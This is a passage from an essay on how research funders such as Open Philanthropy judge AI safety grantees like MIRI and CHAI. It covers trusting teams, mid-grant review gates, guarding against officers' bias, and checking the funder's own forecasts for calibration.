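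MIRI's case doesn't entirely fit this reading. Its funding rose fastest when most of its work was secret, so Open Philanthropy can't have been paying mainly for visible output. Open Philanthropy also didn't agree with MIRI's research agenda. It made the first grant partly because MIRI was unusually pessimistic about standard approaches to safety, and it wanted some people in the field to think that way. But with little else to judge, Open Philanthropy may have relied more on its general trust in MIRI.

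When results are years away, a judgement about the team may be the most useful one available. Sempere found that grantees who had already done similar work did significantly better, and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute chooses scientists largely on their records. After a year of working together, a grants officer will also have seen whether the team hires well, tells the funder about problems, and drops ideas that aren't working, even if the research question will take five years to answer.

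Some of that information was available before the award, though. A researcher's past experience is on their CV, so it can't justify a gate at month twelve. The gate is useful only for what the funder learns from the team's behaviour during the year. In MIRI's 2020 announcement, for example, the leaders publicly gave up their favourite project and said they didn't know why it had failed. A funder could reasonably then trust them more, think less of the project, and give them money to try something else.

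Grants officers can also easily bias their judgements about people in favour of someone they like. To guard against this, the funder can ask the team at the start what result would make it abandon its method, then compare the answer with what the team does if it gets that result. The funder can also make many forecasts like the one for CHAI. One outcome can't show whether a 50% forecast was good, but a funder with 60 grants could make three or four forecasts about each and check how often the events it thought 80% likely happened. Within two years it would know whether it was right to rely on its opinions of teams as much as it did, at least on matters like hiring and delivery.
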